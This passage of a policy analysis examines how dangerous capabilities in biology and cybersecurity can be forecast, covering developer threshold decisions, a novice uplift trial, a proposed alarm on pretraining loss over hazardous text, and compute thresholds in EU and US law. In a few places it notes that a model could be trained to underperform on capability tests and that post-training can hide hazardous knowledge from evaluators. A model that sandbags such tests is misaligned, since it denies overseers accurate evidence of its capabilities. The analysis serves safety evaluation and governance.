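Developers have now made enough public decisions about dangerous capabilities to show what they rely on in practice.

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High for biology, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats it as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution |
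| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic finds CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity |
| 30 October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | OpenAI rates it High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity |

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 drew on trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, expert attempts to get dangerous help from it, virology tasks, and knowledge questions. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the level of uplift that calls for ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. OpenAI likewise said in July 2025 that it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

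The decision on Astra was firmer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations after first suspecting that the model might be Critical. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that, with suitable tools, can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended targets and turn them into working attacks largely on its own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same finding, because Opus 5.5 differed only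 modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, points to how much the Mythos 5.1 finding depends on manual tests.

The companies justified these decisions by citing test scores, expert probing, comparisons with earlier models and their own judgement. None cited pretraining loss, though it may still have helped them plan the training runs and decide when to start testing.

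The record is also poor evidence for checking a forecast. The first three decisions were precautions, so they show when a developer could no longer rule out a capability, which could be well before the model had it. The definitions have changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes how Anthropic reworded CB-2 from assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing to requiring that a model substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the newer wording reads like a higher bar. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is also revising its framework.

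GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how much a score can depend on safeguards alone. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, so its pretraining loss is identical. But OpenAI lets approved life-science organisations ask it more than they can ask Astra. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. To estimate how much the model might know despite its refusals, OpenAI also counts each refusal as a correct answer. This raises the score to 85.0%, above the 80% that the company takes as a sign of High capability.

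GPT-6.1 Terra reached the Critical level within two months of Astra, and OpenAI charges a tenth as much per token for it as for Astra. Price doesn't measure training compute, since it also reflects running costs and commercial strategy. Still, if cheaper models keep reaching the same level so soon, a forecast based on the compute of the first model to reach it will quickly go out of date.

### A randomised trial with novices

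Even with a perfect forecast of a test score, forecasters would still have to translate the score into uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes the largest public randomised trial of that step. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies were rare, and typically were short or had ten or fewer participants.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a series of laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. They registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and in a pooled analysis the researchers estimated that its success rate on a typical task was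 about 1.4 times the internet group's. But the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the result is compatible with no benefit or with a large one.

The trial took place in mid-2025, after OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of the virologists it was compared with on troubleshooting questions. Test scores that high evidently didn't mean a large, clear advantage for beginners in the lab. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks don't measure whether a novice can get expert-level answers out of a model, or apply them over a long and complicated task. A novice may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may describe it too vaguely for the model to help.

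So few people in either group finished the whole series that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Its results also can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. But the trial ran within months of the precautionary decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, which suggests that the companies' tests may have indicated danger before the models gave novices much practical help.

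## Measuring loss on hazardous text during training

If a developer adds specialist text only to its largest training run, a forecast based on smaller models won't account for it, and the average loss will barely change. The obvious remedy is to measure the loss on the hazardous subject directly. A developer would set aside some text on that subject, test each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on it during pretraining, and raise an alarm if the loss on that text fell faster than expected.

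This avoids the dilution problem, because a fall in the domain loss shows up in full however small the domain's token share is.

No developer seems to have published an account of using loss on hazardous text as an alarm while pretraining a language model, and detailed proposals are hard to find. Measuring loss by subject is routine, though. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of training models to imitate other models, reports perplexity on 11 collections that include code, court cases and biomedical questions. The validation set for OLMo 3, an open model, has 18,523 documents from sources such as books, Reddit and scientific papers, according to *Byte Language Models* (2026). Researchers use these collections to compare models and training methods. An alarm would mainly need different documents and a rule for when to act.

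### The procedure

1. Have experts choose documents on the hazardous subject, or on a proxy for it, and store them where only a few people have access.
2. Search the training data for copies of these documents, and drop any that turn up from the test corpus. Otherwise a low loss might only mean that the model has memorised the page.
3. Choose a control subject, which is harmless text that resembles the hazardous text in style, length and difficulty. For virology papers, this could be papers on plant biology.
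4. Score every checkpoint on the same passages from both collections.
5. Forecast both losses with scaling laws fitted to smaller models, using the same mix of data.
6. Before the run starts, decide how far the hazardous loss may fall below its forecast.
7. If a checkpoint crosses that line, test what the model can actually do, then decide whether to continue.

Suppose that at some checkpoint the forecast loss on the hazardous text is 2.40 nats and the measured loss is 2.34, while the forecast loss on the control text is 2.30 and the measured loss is 2.29. The hazardous loss is 0.06 nats below its forecast, and the control loss is 0.01 below. The shared 0.01 probably comes from something general, such as better extraction of text from scientific PDFs, which leaves 0.05 nats unexplained.

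This kind of alarm misses a model that learns the hazardous subject exactly as fast as predicted, because the unexplained fall in loss stays at zero while the model gets steadily closer to being dangerous. A developer would therefore need a second alarm set at a fixed level of domain loss, such as the loss of an earlier model that came close to a capability threshold.

A fixed level only works if the two models' losses are comparable, so models that split text into tokens differently need a common unit. The usual one is bits per byte of text:

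bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats / ln 2)

Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5. Both have a loss of 0.72 bits per byte. Perplexity also depends heavily on the unit. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) reports perplexities of about 2.25 per byte and 75 to 81 per word for the same models on the same Wikipedia text.

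### How much text an alarm needs

Suppose an evaluator compares two checkpoints on the same tokens and takes the difference in loss on each token. Pairing them like this helps because a token that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ, detecting an average fall of δ takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

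independent tokens. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real fall of that size. With σ at 1 nat and δ at 0.02 nats, n is 19,600, or about 20,000 tokens. A fall of 0.02 nats is small, since it means that the model typically gives the right token only 2% more probability than before.

Tokens from the same document aren't independent, however, because a model that has learned about a paper's topic will probably do better throughout the paper. If the differences within a document have a correlation of ρ and the evaluator scores m tokens per document, the number of tokens needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The correlations in this table are illustrative.

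| Correlation within a document | Tokens scored per document | Total tokens needed | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 20,000 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 117,000 | 235 |
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 1.2 million | 200 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 510,000 | 1,020 |
| 0.05 | 6,000 | 5.9 million | 980 |

The number of documents matters much more than their length, so it is better to score short passages from many papers. Papers in the WMDP team's biology collection average about 6,000 tokens. Scoring whole papers of that length takes over ten times as many tokens as scoring a 500-token passage from each, but barely reduces the number of papers needed.

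These quantities are manageable. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) scores every model on the same 5 million tokens from each of three web collections, enough to cover all but the last row of the table. The added compute is also small. Scoring a token takes about a third of the operations needed to train on it, so 50 checks of 500,000 tokens each would add less than 0.001% to the compute used to train Chinchilla.

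Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each of 50 independent checks had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run would be 92%. The real figure would be lower because consecutive checkpoints are similar, but the developer would still need a stricter test. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per check raises the number of independent tokens needed from about 20,000 to about 43,000.

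Forecast error is a harder problem because more test text doesn't reduce it. In the Delphi runs, the best forecasting method missed the largest model's average loss by 0.032 nats. If forecasts for a hazardous subject are off by as much, forecast error alone could set off an alarm at 0.02 nats or keep it from going off. Subtracting the control removes only the part of the error that both subjects share. Seed noise, which affects domain loss as well as average loss, adds to the uncertainty.

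A practical alarm would probably need a threshold of at least 0.05 nats, which could still be early enough. If the domain loss is about 2.5 nats and follows Kaplan and colleagues' law for general text, an ordinary run would need 1.5 times the compute to lower it by 0.05 nats. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy would correspond to a fall of about 0.21 nats. Loss could fall at quite different rates in real subjects, so a developer would have to measure those rates on smaller models.

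### Signal where benchmarks give none

The best evidence that domain loss could work comes from Rathi and Radford's experiments with medicine. They tested their smaller models on medical exam questions, but even the unfiltered models were too weak for the scores to show whether filtering had any effect. The effect was visible in the loss on medical articles, which was consistently higher for models trained with token filtering than for models trained with document filtering or no filtering.

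A low test score can also come from unfamiliarity with the test format. Rathi and Radford's largest models answered 23% of held-out questions correctly before fine-tuning on multiple-choice examples, no better than guessing, and 66% afterwards. The fine-tuning probably improved their reading skill somewhat as well as teaching the format, but a test in an unfamiliar format can clearly understate what a model has learned. Measuring loss on plain text avoids this problem, so an evaluator can use domain loss on early checkpoints that can't yet answer questions.

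Medicine made up at least 9% of Rathi and Radford's training text, and filtering removed most of it, so the differences in loss were large. They also used loss to compare finished models, not to give warnings during training. No one has yet tested whether loss on text about a much rarer subject would give useful warning that a model is learning it.

Testing whether loss on hazardous text gives early warning would take some care. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) covers a related problem, using monitors to predict when a model is about to start repeating itself as it writes. On common metrics, a monitor gets credit for flagging the failure even if the repetition is already visible. To measure early warning, an evaluator has to know when the failure began and set the alarm threshold in advance. Under those conditions, six simple monitors that used only the text or the model's confidence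 did little better than random alarms.

That study is only an analogy for pretraining, but the same two requirements apply. A developer could meet them with harmless text by adding articles about invented people or places partway through a small training run. The developer could then check whether the domain-loss alarm went off before the model could answer questions about their content, and how often it went off in runs without the articles.

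### Biological sequence models

Developers of biological sequence models have come closest to using domain loss as a safety check. These models predict DNA or protein sequences much as a language model predicts words. A DNA model that gave the four letters equal probability would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that has learned something about a group of organisms has a lower perplexity on their sequences.

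Evo 2 is a family of DNA models with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on data that excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the model's perplexity on the excluded viruses was high. They also found no correlation between the model's probabilities and the effects of mutations on proteins from human viruses. On bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects were competitive with those of leading protein models.

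The model had high loss on the withheld subject and was also poor at doing anything useful with it. This fits the assumption behind an alarm based on domain loss, which is that high loss goes with low capability. It is a single case, though, and Brixi and colleagues used perplexity to confirm that an exclusion had worked, not to watch for an unexpected fall.

The developers of the protein model ESM3 also withheld viral data, but according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), they tested safety differently, by repurposing an existing performance benchmark.

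*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity on viral sequences as one of three formal measures of risk, alongside two prediction tasks. In its tests and those in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuning could narrow Evo 2's perplexity gap, in some cases quickly, so a high loss on withheld data describes only the model as released.

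Domain loss could also test claims that a subject is too rare in the training data to matter. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model trained on viral proteins, argues that viruses that infect humans probably have limited influence on the model because they make up only 0.2% of the viruses in its data. That may be right, but models can learn a lot from a small share of their data, so measuring the loss on held-out sequences from those viruses would be a more direct check.

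### Objections to domain loss

A model can lower its loss on virology papers just by learning how virologists write. To reduce this effect in their own test text, Rathi and Radford used a language model to remove documents that weren't about medicine, then removed unrelated tokens from the rest. Comparing the loss with that on a control subject written in a similar style would account for much of the remaining effect. These steps still don't isolate the facts, because most tokens related to medicine don't state one. In the earlier example of a domain where one token in a thousand states a fact, learning all of those facts lowered the domain loss by less than 0.005 nats, which is too little to trigger an alarm at any realistic threshold.

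A low loss also doesn't guarantee a usable skill. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how well models handle very long texts, found at most a slight correlation between that ability and loss, even when the loss was measured on long texts. This is a reason to follow the alarm with capability tests before concluding that the model is dangerous. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost only some testing time.

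The opposite error, where a high domain loss makes a dangerous model look safe, is more worrying. Filtered models that knew little biology could still use biological information given in the prompt, so a model with a high domain loss may still help someone who already has the documents. A high loss can also be superficial. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models treated with the unlearning method RMU started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models, but their loss dropped steeply almost as soon as further training began. Domain loss is therefore better evidence that a model has learned something than that it hasn't.

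Practical skill is the hardest case because people seldom write it down. A developer could add lab notebooks and other sources that record some of it to the corpus, but cannot measure loss on what nobody has written. If a model works out how to troubleshoot an experiment through general reasoning, its loss on the hazardous corpus may not fall any faster than its loss on the control. The alarm therefore seems limited to detecting knowledge.

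Post-training is another difficulty because it can add skills after the last pretraining checkpoint. Measuring the finished assistant's loss on the same corpus would only partly help, because training a model to write like an assistant could raise its loss on scientific papers without removing any knowledge. The developer would have to rely on capability tests at that stage.

Those tests are also limited because post-training can hide a model's knowledge. *DANGERLENS* (2026) describes pairs of models that refused harmful requests at similar rates but differed in how accessible hazardous concepts were in their internal activity. They also responded differently to later exposure to the same harmful material. The study used three sizes of an older open model, so it provides little evidence about how common this is. Still, recording the domain loss before post-training would be useful, since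 refusals can't affect it.

The corpus is itself sensitive, because a well-chosen collection of hazardous documents would save an attacker much of the work of finding them. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP team shares its biology papers only with people who register, even though those papers contain only proxy knowledge. But the alarm needs hundreds of documents rather than tens of thousands, and the developer can report one average figure without revealing how the model did on any document. Using proxy text lowers the risk further but makes the alarm less specific. An outside body could hold the corpus instead, but the developer would then have to share its checkpoints or run the outside body's test on its own machines.

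Finally, a developer could raise the loss on hazardous text without removing the dangerous capability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is a somewhat "privileged" measure of their loss-masking method, which lets a model read medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. Because the method directly raises the loss, they also gave their largest models exam questions. A developer might do something similar by accident if, after an alarm, its engineers filtered out training text that resembles the test corpus. This would raise the loss on that corpus but leave related knowledge in place.

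Keeping the corpus away from the people who choose the training data would help, as would replacing part of it from time to time. A company that uses the alarm only for its own decisions has little reason to cheat, but it would have more if a low domain loss triggered burdensome legal duties.

### Scoring the correct answers instead

A developer could also use a set of questions and track the probability that the model gives to each correct answer. This keeps the smoothness of a loss but concentrates on facts that experts consider important. The measure is

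bits per byte = −log₂ P(answer | question) / bytes in the answer

A model that assigns a probability of 0.01 to a 12-byte answer has a loss of 0.55 bits per byte, and one that assigns 0.9 has a loss of 0.01.

*Signal and Noise* compares this measure with ordinary benchmark scores, using the ratio of the spread between models to the fluctuation during training. Switching to this measure raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on school maths problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of short programming tasks. Across all the benchmarks, the switch reduced scaling-law forecast error in 73% of cases. It helped most on tasks that small models couldn't do at all, which is the situation early in a training run. In Rathi and Radford's tests, choosing the answer with the lowest loss also separated filtered from unfiltered models much as ordinary multiple choice did.

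This approach is far more sensitive to individual facts than domain loss. Suppose a model learns 3% of the facts in WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, raising its probability for each of those answers from 0.01 to 0.9. The average loss per answer falls by 0.135 nats. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 1 nat, a test with this many questions can detect a fall of about 0.08 nats, so it would detect this change. In ordinary documents where one token in a thousand states a fact, learning 3% of those facts would lower the domain loss by only about 0.0001 nats.

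A question set covers only the topics that the experts who wrote it thought to include, and questions take a lot of work to write. Published questions may also end up in training data, where the model can memorise the answers. A model might also know a fact but prefer a different wording, and so give the expected answer a low probability. Domain loss needs no questions and could reveal progress on topics the experts overlooked, provided that the model learned enough about those topics to change the loss. A developer with a corpus and a question set could score every checkpoint on both with little extra effort, then investigate if either result departed from its forecast.

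## What the argument means for compute thresholds in law

Measuring loss on hazardous text requires a sensitive corpus and access to a developer's checkpoints, so for now it is more practical for companies than for regulators. Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training compute, which a company can estimate before it has a model to test.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Main duties above the line | Status |
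|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (guideline) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California and New York frontier laws | 10^26 | Incident reports and, for the largest developers, published safety plans | Signed in 2025 |
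| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The European Commission uses the lower EU threshold to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The threshold comes from its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and applies to models that can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They describe compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

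The AI Act itself sets the upper threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement with fines starts on 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

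Amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they didn't suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold also stayed the same.

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides for both errors. A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, and the model's capabilities. Recital 111 gives autonomy and access to tools as further examples.

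In the US, Executive Order 14110 (2023) required companies to tell the government about training runs above its compute thresholds, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. It didn't directly require the tests, though Heim and Koessler thought it put strong pressure on companies to run them. After the order was revoked, states passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act reserves its fuller duties for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold.

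### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter because it can be measured early and verified easily, and because a compute threshold is hard to evade. Regulators use similar rough filters elsewhere. In an ecological risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does the expensive work only for contaminants that exceed it. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

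They argue that such a law should match each duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties such as notification and testing. Burdensome or permanent duties should depend on a more direct measure of the risk, such as the results of those tests. For example, a developer might have to take strict security precautions during a large training run but could relax them if the model turned out to be harmless.

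Sara Hooker, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), questions whether compute tracks risk well enough to be used in legal thresholds and warns that such thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises real problems but misjudges what the thresholds are for. The thresholds serve as a filter, so they can be useful despite errors that would be unacceptable in a final judgement.

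That reply works for models above the compute threshold, which go on to a better test, but less well for models below it, which nobody has to test. Hooker's worry that thresholds will become obsolete also gets stronger as training methods improve, because developers can then reach a given ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler accept this, but expect the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust.

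In Heim and Koessler's provisional ranking of possible measures, loss tracks risk somewhat better than compute does, but a developer can't measure it before training and outsiders would find it harder to verify. For a rare domain, average loss would be much less useful for tracking risk and would lose most of its advantage over compute. Effective compute has the same weakness because, as Heim and Koessler point out, it tracks risk only as well as the performance measure it is based on. If that measure is average loss, a regulator would learn little from it about a model's virology capabilities.

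### Where the rare-domain argument applies

Under the argument about rare domains, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could still be dangerous in a particular subject, because a developer can change a tiny share of the training text without changing the amount of compute. The AI Act is consistent with this. It presumes that models above the threshold have high-impact capabilities, but it doesn't presume that models below it are safe. Regulators and developers may nevertheless treat the absence of a duty to test as a sign that a model has no dangerous capabilities.

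The argument also weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that developers can't evade a compute threshold without making their models weaker. The claim is true of general ability, but a developer interested in one subject could cut general training and keep the specialist text. The model would then lose much less of its knowledge of that subject than of everything else.

The argument is a weaker objection to compute thresholds when they are used to filter for broadly capable models. Among the models that Ren and colleagues studied, WMDP scores closely followed training compute. Many of the skills that worry regulators, particularly in cybersecurity, also depend heavily on general ability. A threshold set well below the training compute of the most worrying models should therefore catch most of them, for the same reason that a low trigger caught nearly all the dangerous models in the earlier example.

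### A model below the line with a specialist corpus

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, which is below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25. The company then adds 3 billion tokens of specialist text, counting repeats. The extra training uses about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP and raises the total by 0.02%. To reach the threshold, the company would have to add nearly 9 trillion tokens, about three thousand times the amount of specialist text it added.

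This model was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, so in the EU its provider would have to document it and publish a summary of its training content, but wouldn't have to test it for dangerous capabilities. California's and New York's compute thresholds are higher than the EU's.

The Commission could designate the model, and the quality of its training data would count in that decision. But someone would first have to notice the problem, and the general benchmarks most people look at might show nothing unusual. It is unclear whether excellence in one narrow subject would be enough for designation. The Act requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A regulator could compare models subject by subject, but Recital 111 also describes generality as something that thresholds and tests should predict, which suggests comparing models as a whole.

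The Commission seems in no hurry to develop this route. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press coverage of an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had given lower priority. The criteria matter more for rare domains, since no single compute figure can reflect what is in the training data.

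The specialised models built so far give only modest grounds for worry that such a model would be dangerous. Foundation-Sec-8B matched a model almost nine times its size on one security task, but showed no gain on two broader tests. If that pattern holds, training on a specialist corpus could help as much as a ninefold increase in compute for some kinds of knowledge and hardly at all for others. A corpus of private text might help more.

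### Narrow models outside the rules

A model can also be too narrow for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The Commission's guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP that still don't count as general-purpose, because they only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. By the same reasoning, a language model competent only in one branch of biology might fall outside the rules, however good it was in that branch.

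Models of DNA or proteins fail the guidelines' indicative test at any amount of compute, because they don't generate language, or images or video from text. Heim and Koessler note that other laws partly cover dangerous models that need little compute. The gap in the AI Act is still odd, because the more a model's abilities are concentrated in one subject, the less likely it is to face these duties.

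### A model above the line with the domain removed

If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP after carefully filtering biology proxy text from its data, it has to notify the Commission and carry out the full set of evaluations, just like a developer that filtered nothing.

The compute figure could greatly overstate what this model knows about biology. A 30-fold slowdown, like the one Rathi and Radford found for medicine with document filtering, would put the model on a par with an ordinary one trained with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, at least in that subject. (This is a very long extrapolation, because the new model would have about 50,000 times as much training compute as theirs.)

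Filtering probably wouldn't exempt the developer from the duties altogether. It barely affected general ability in O'Brien and colleagues' study, so a similar model above 10^25 would still have broad capabilities. It could also be dangerous in cybersecurity, or help someone who supplied the missing biology in a prompt. The biology tests would be worthwhile even if they found nothing, because they would show whether the filter had worked.

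The published experiments suggest that compute is more likely to overstate a model's knowledge of one subject, because text about it was filtered out of the training data, than to understate it by much, because such text was added. Understating it is the more serious error, since it could mean that nobody tests a dangerous model, while overstating it leads to some unnecessary testing.

A law that treats filtered and unfiltered models alike also gives developers little reason to filter. Under the approach Heim and Koessler recommend, the filtered model would face the same tests, but its biology safeguards could be lighter if it scored poorly.

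### Raising the line

The 10^25 threshold will probably come under pressure to move. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the European Commission hadn't committed to one. The Commission has said it could change the figure, add further thresholds, or do both, so that the rules keep singling out the most advanced models.

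In July 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that the most advanced models used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in training, and that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the range would have risen more than 20-fold by October 2026. A threshold set at the bottom of the 2024 range would now be far below the compute used to train the most advanced models.

For general capability, there is a reasonable case for raising the threshold, because regulators have limited staff and have learned more about models of that size. But a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer because other models have grown larger. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models of the day, whereas the specialist knowledge that makes an attack easier is closer to a fixed amount. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, developers would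 no longer automatically have to test models between the old and new thresholds, including any trained on an unusual amount of specialist text.

There is also an argument for lowering the compute threshold. If it is meant to track a fixed level of ability, it would have to fall as algorithms improve. It would then cover more small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler don't think better algorithms alone should determine whether to lower it, because society may also get better at defending itself.

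*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a broad set of capability tests to decide when to adjust a compute limit. Regulators would change the limit when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. This would help the limit keep up with general progress in algorithms, but broad tests, like average loss, could miss a gain in one rare subject. This weakness matters more for the paper's proposal than for the EU's threshold, because the proposed limit would prohibit any training above it. A dangerous model trained with less compute than the limit would be allowed.

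### Counting post-training compute

Under *Recital 111*, the total includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as by fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning added at most about 14% to the compute, except for one small robotics model, where it used twice as much as pretraining. They proposed allowing for post-training by setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten.

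Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which makes the broader count easier to defend. That count would catch a model whose post-training used as much compute as its pretraining, but it would do little to catch a small amount of post-training on a rare subject, which can matter a great deal while adding little to the total.

Extra pretraining can use far less compute than the EU's threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Cisco used about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of that, for the extra pretraining that turned Llama 3.1 8B into Foundation-Sec-8B.

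The one-third rule keeps thousands of ordinary fine-tuners out of the system, and even those who exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes. A much lower threshold would bring in hospitals, banks and hobbyists with harmless models. A rule based on what the new data contained would be better targeted, but regulators would need a way to check the data.

Smaller versions of large models pose a different problem, because a small model can learn from a large one's output. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that more efficient variants still count as general-purpose if the larger models they came from did. That closes one easy way around a compute threshold, if the regulator can find out where a small model came from.

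### Lower lines for named domains

The Executive Order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models was meant to address narrow risks directly. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether it made sense. They ask whether more compute reliably makes biological models more dangerous, and whether too many people could cross the threshold for any regulator to keep up.

On the first question, they found little research on scaling laws for biological models, and thought data quality mattered much more for specialised tools than for general models. On the second, they cited an estimate that such tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. By their figures, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips in 2024. At the same rate, 10^23 would cost about $70,000, and hardware gets cheaper every year.

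The Order's wording also shows how hard it is to define a domain. Its lower threshold covered models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". A language model trained on every virology paper would have fallen under the general threshold of 10^26 operations, because papers are text rather than sequence data. So would a model whose training data was 10% DNA sequences.

A regulator that instead counted only the compute a developer used on text from the named domain would have to track tiny amounts. An A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a single one could in principle have done Cisco's specialised pretraining in nine days. No regulator could watch everyone with that much hardware, and deciding which tokens belonged to the domain would raise all the counting problems described earlier.

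A domain-specific compute threshold is more practical for sequence models than for language models, because their data comes with labels and relatively few organisations train large sequence models. For language models, a general compute threshold combined with questions about the training data would probably be easier to administer.

### Duties based on the developer

Another approach is to regulate the company rather than the model. A law could cover every model from a developer above some level of revenue or AI spending, regardless of how much compute each model used. A large company would then have to test a small specialist biology model if it released one. These companies already have staff who can run such tests, and lawmakers wouldn't need to set a new compute threshold each time algorithms improved.

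California's revenue test instead narrows the compute test. A developer faces the fuller duties only if it exceeds both thresholds, so those duties don't cover a rich company's small models.

Rules based on a developer's spending would miss a small company or university group that trains a model on an unusual corpus. They would also cover many harmless models from large companies, and a company might move risky work to a separate firm to stay below the threshold. Spending indicates fairly well which developers can afford to comply, but it is poor evidence of what data a particular model was trained on.

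### Capability tests below the line

Testing what a model can do is the most direct answer to the rare-domain problem. Heim and Koessler want to keep testing as a second stage, because good tests are slow and expensive, and a developer can't run them before training. Proving that a model lacks a skill is also hard. Slightly different wording can change a result, and a developer could choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can only find dangers someone has thought to look for.

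The cost of full evaluations is a reason not to require them for every model above 10^23 FLOP. Trials with human participants could cost far more than the compute used to train the smallest of these models, which is about $70,000. A short set of questions on a few named subjects would cost much less. WMDP is suitable for this first screening because a low score is more informative than a high one. The law could then require more careful tests only for models with high scores.

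Some of the questions would have to be kept private, and testers would need a version of the model with its refusals removed. A regulator could remove the refusals from an open-weight model without the developer's help. For a closed model, it would have to rely on the developer's own results or obtain special access, which makes the check much harder to verify than a compute total.

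## Disclosure of what models are trained on

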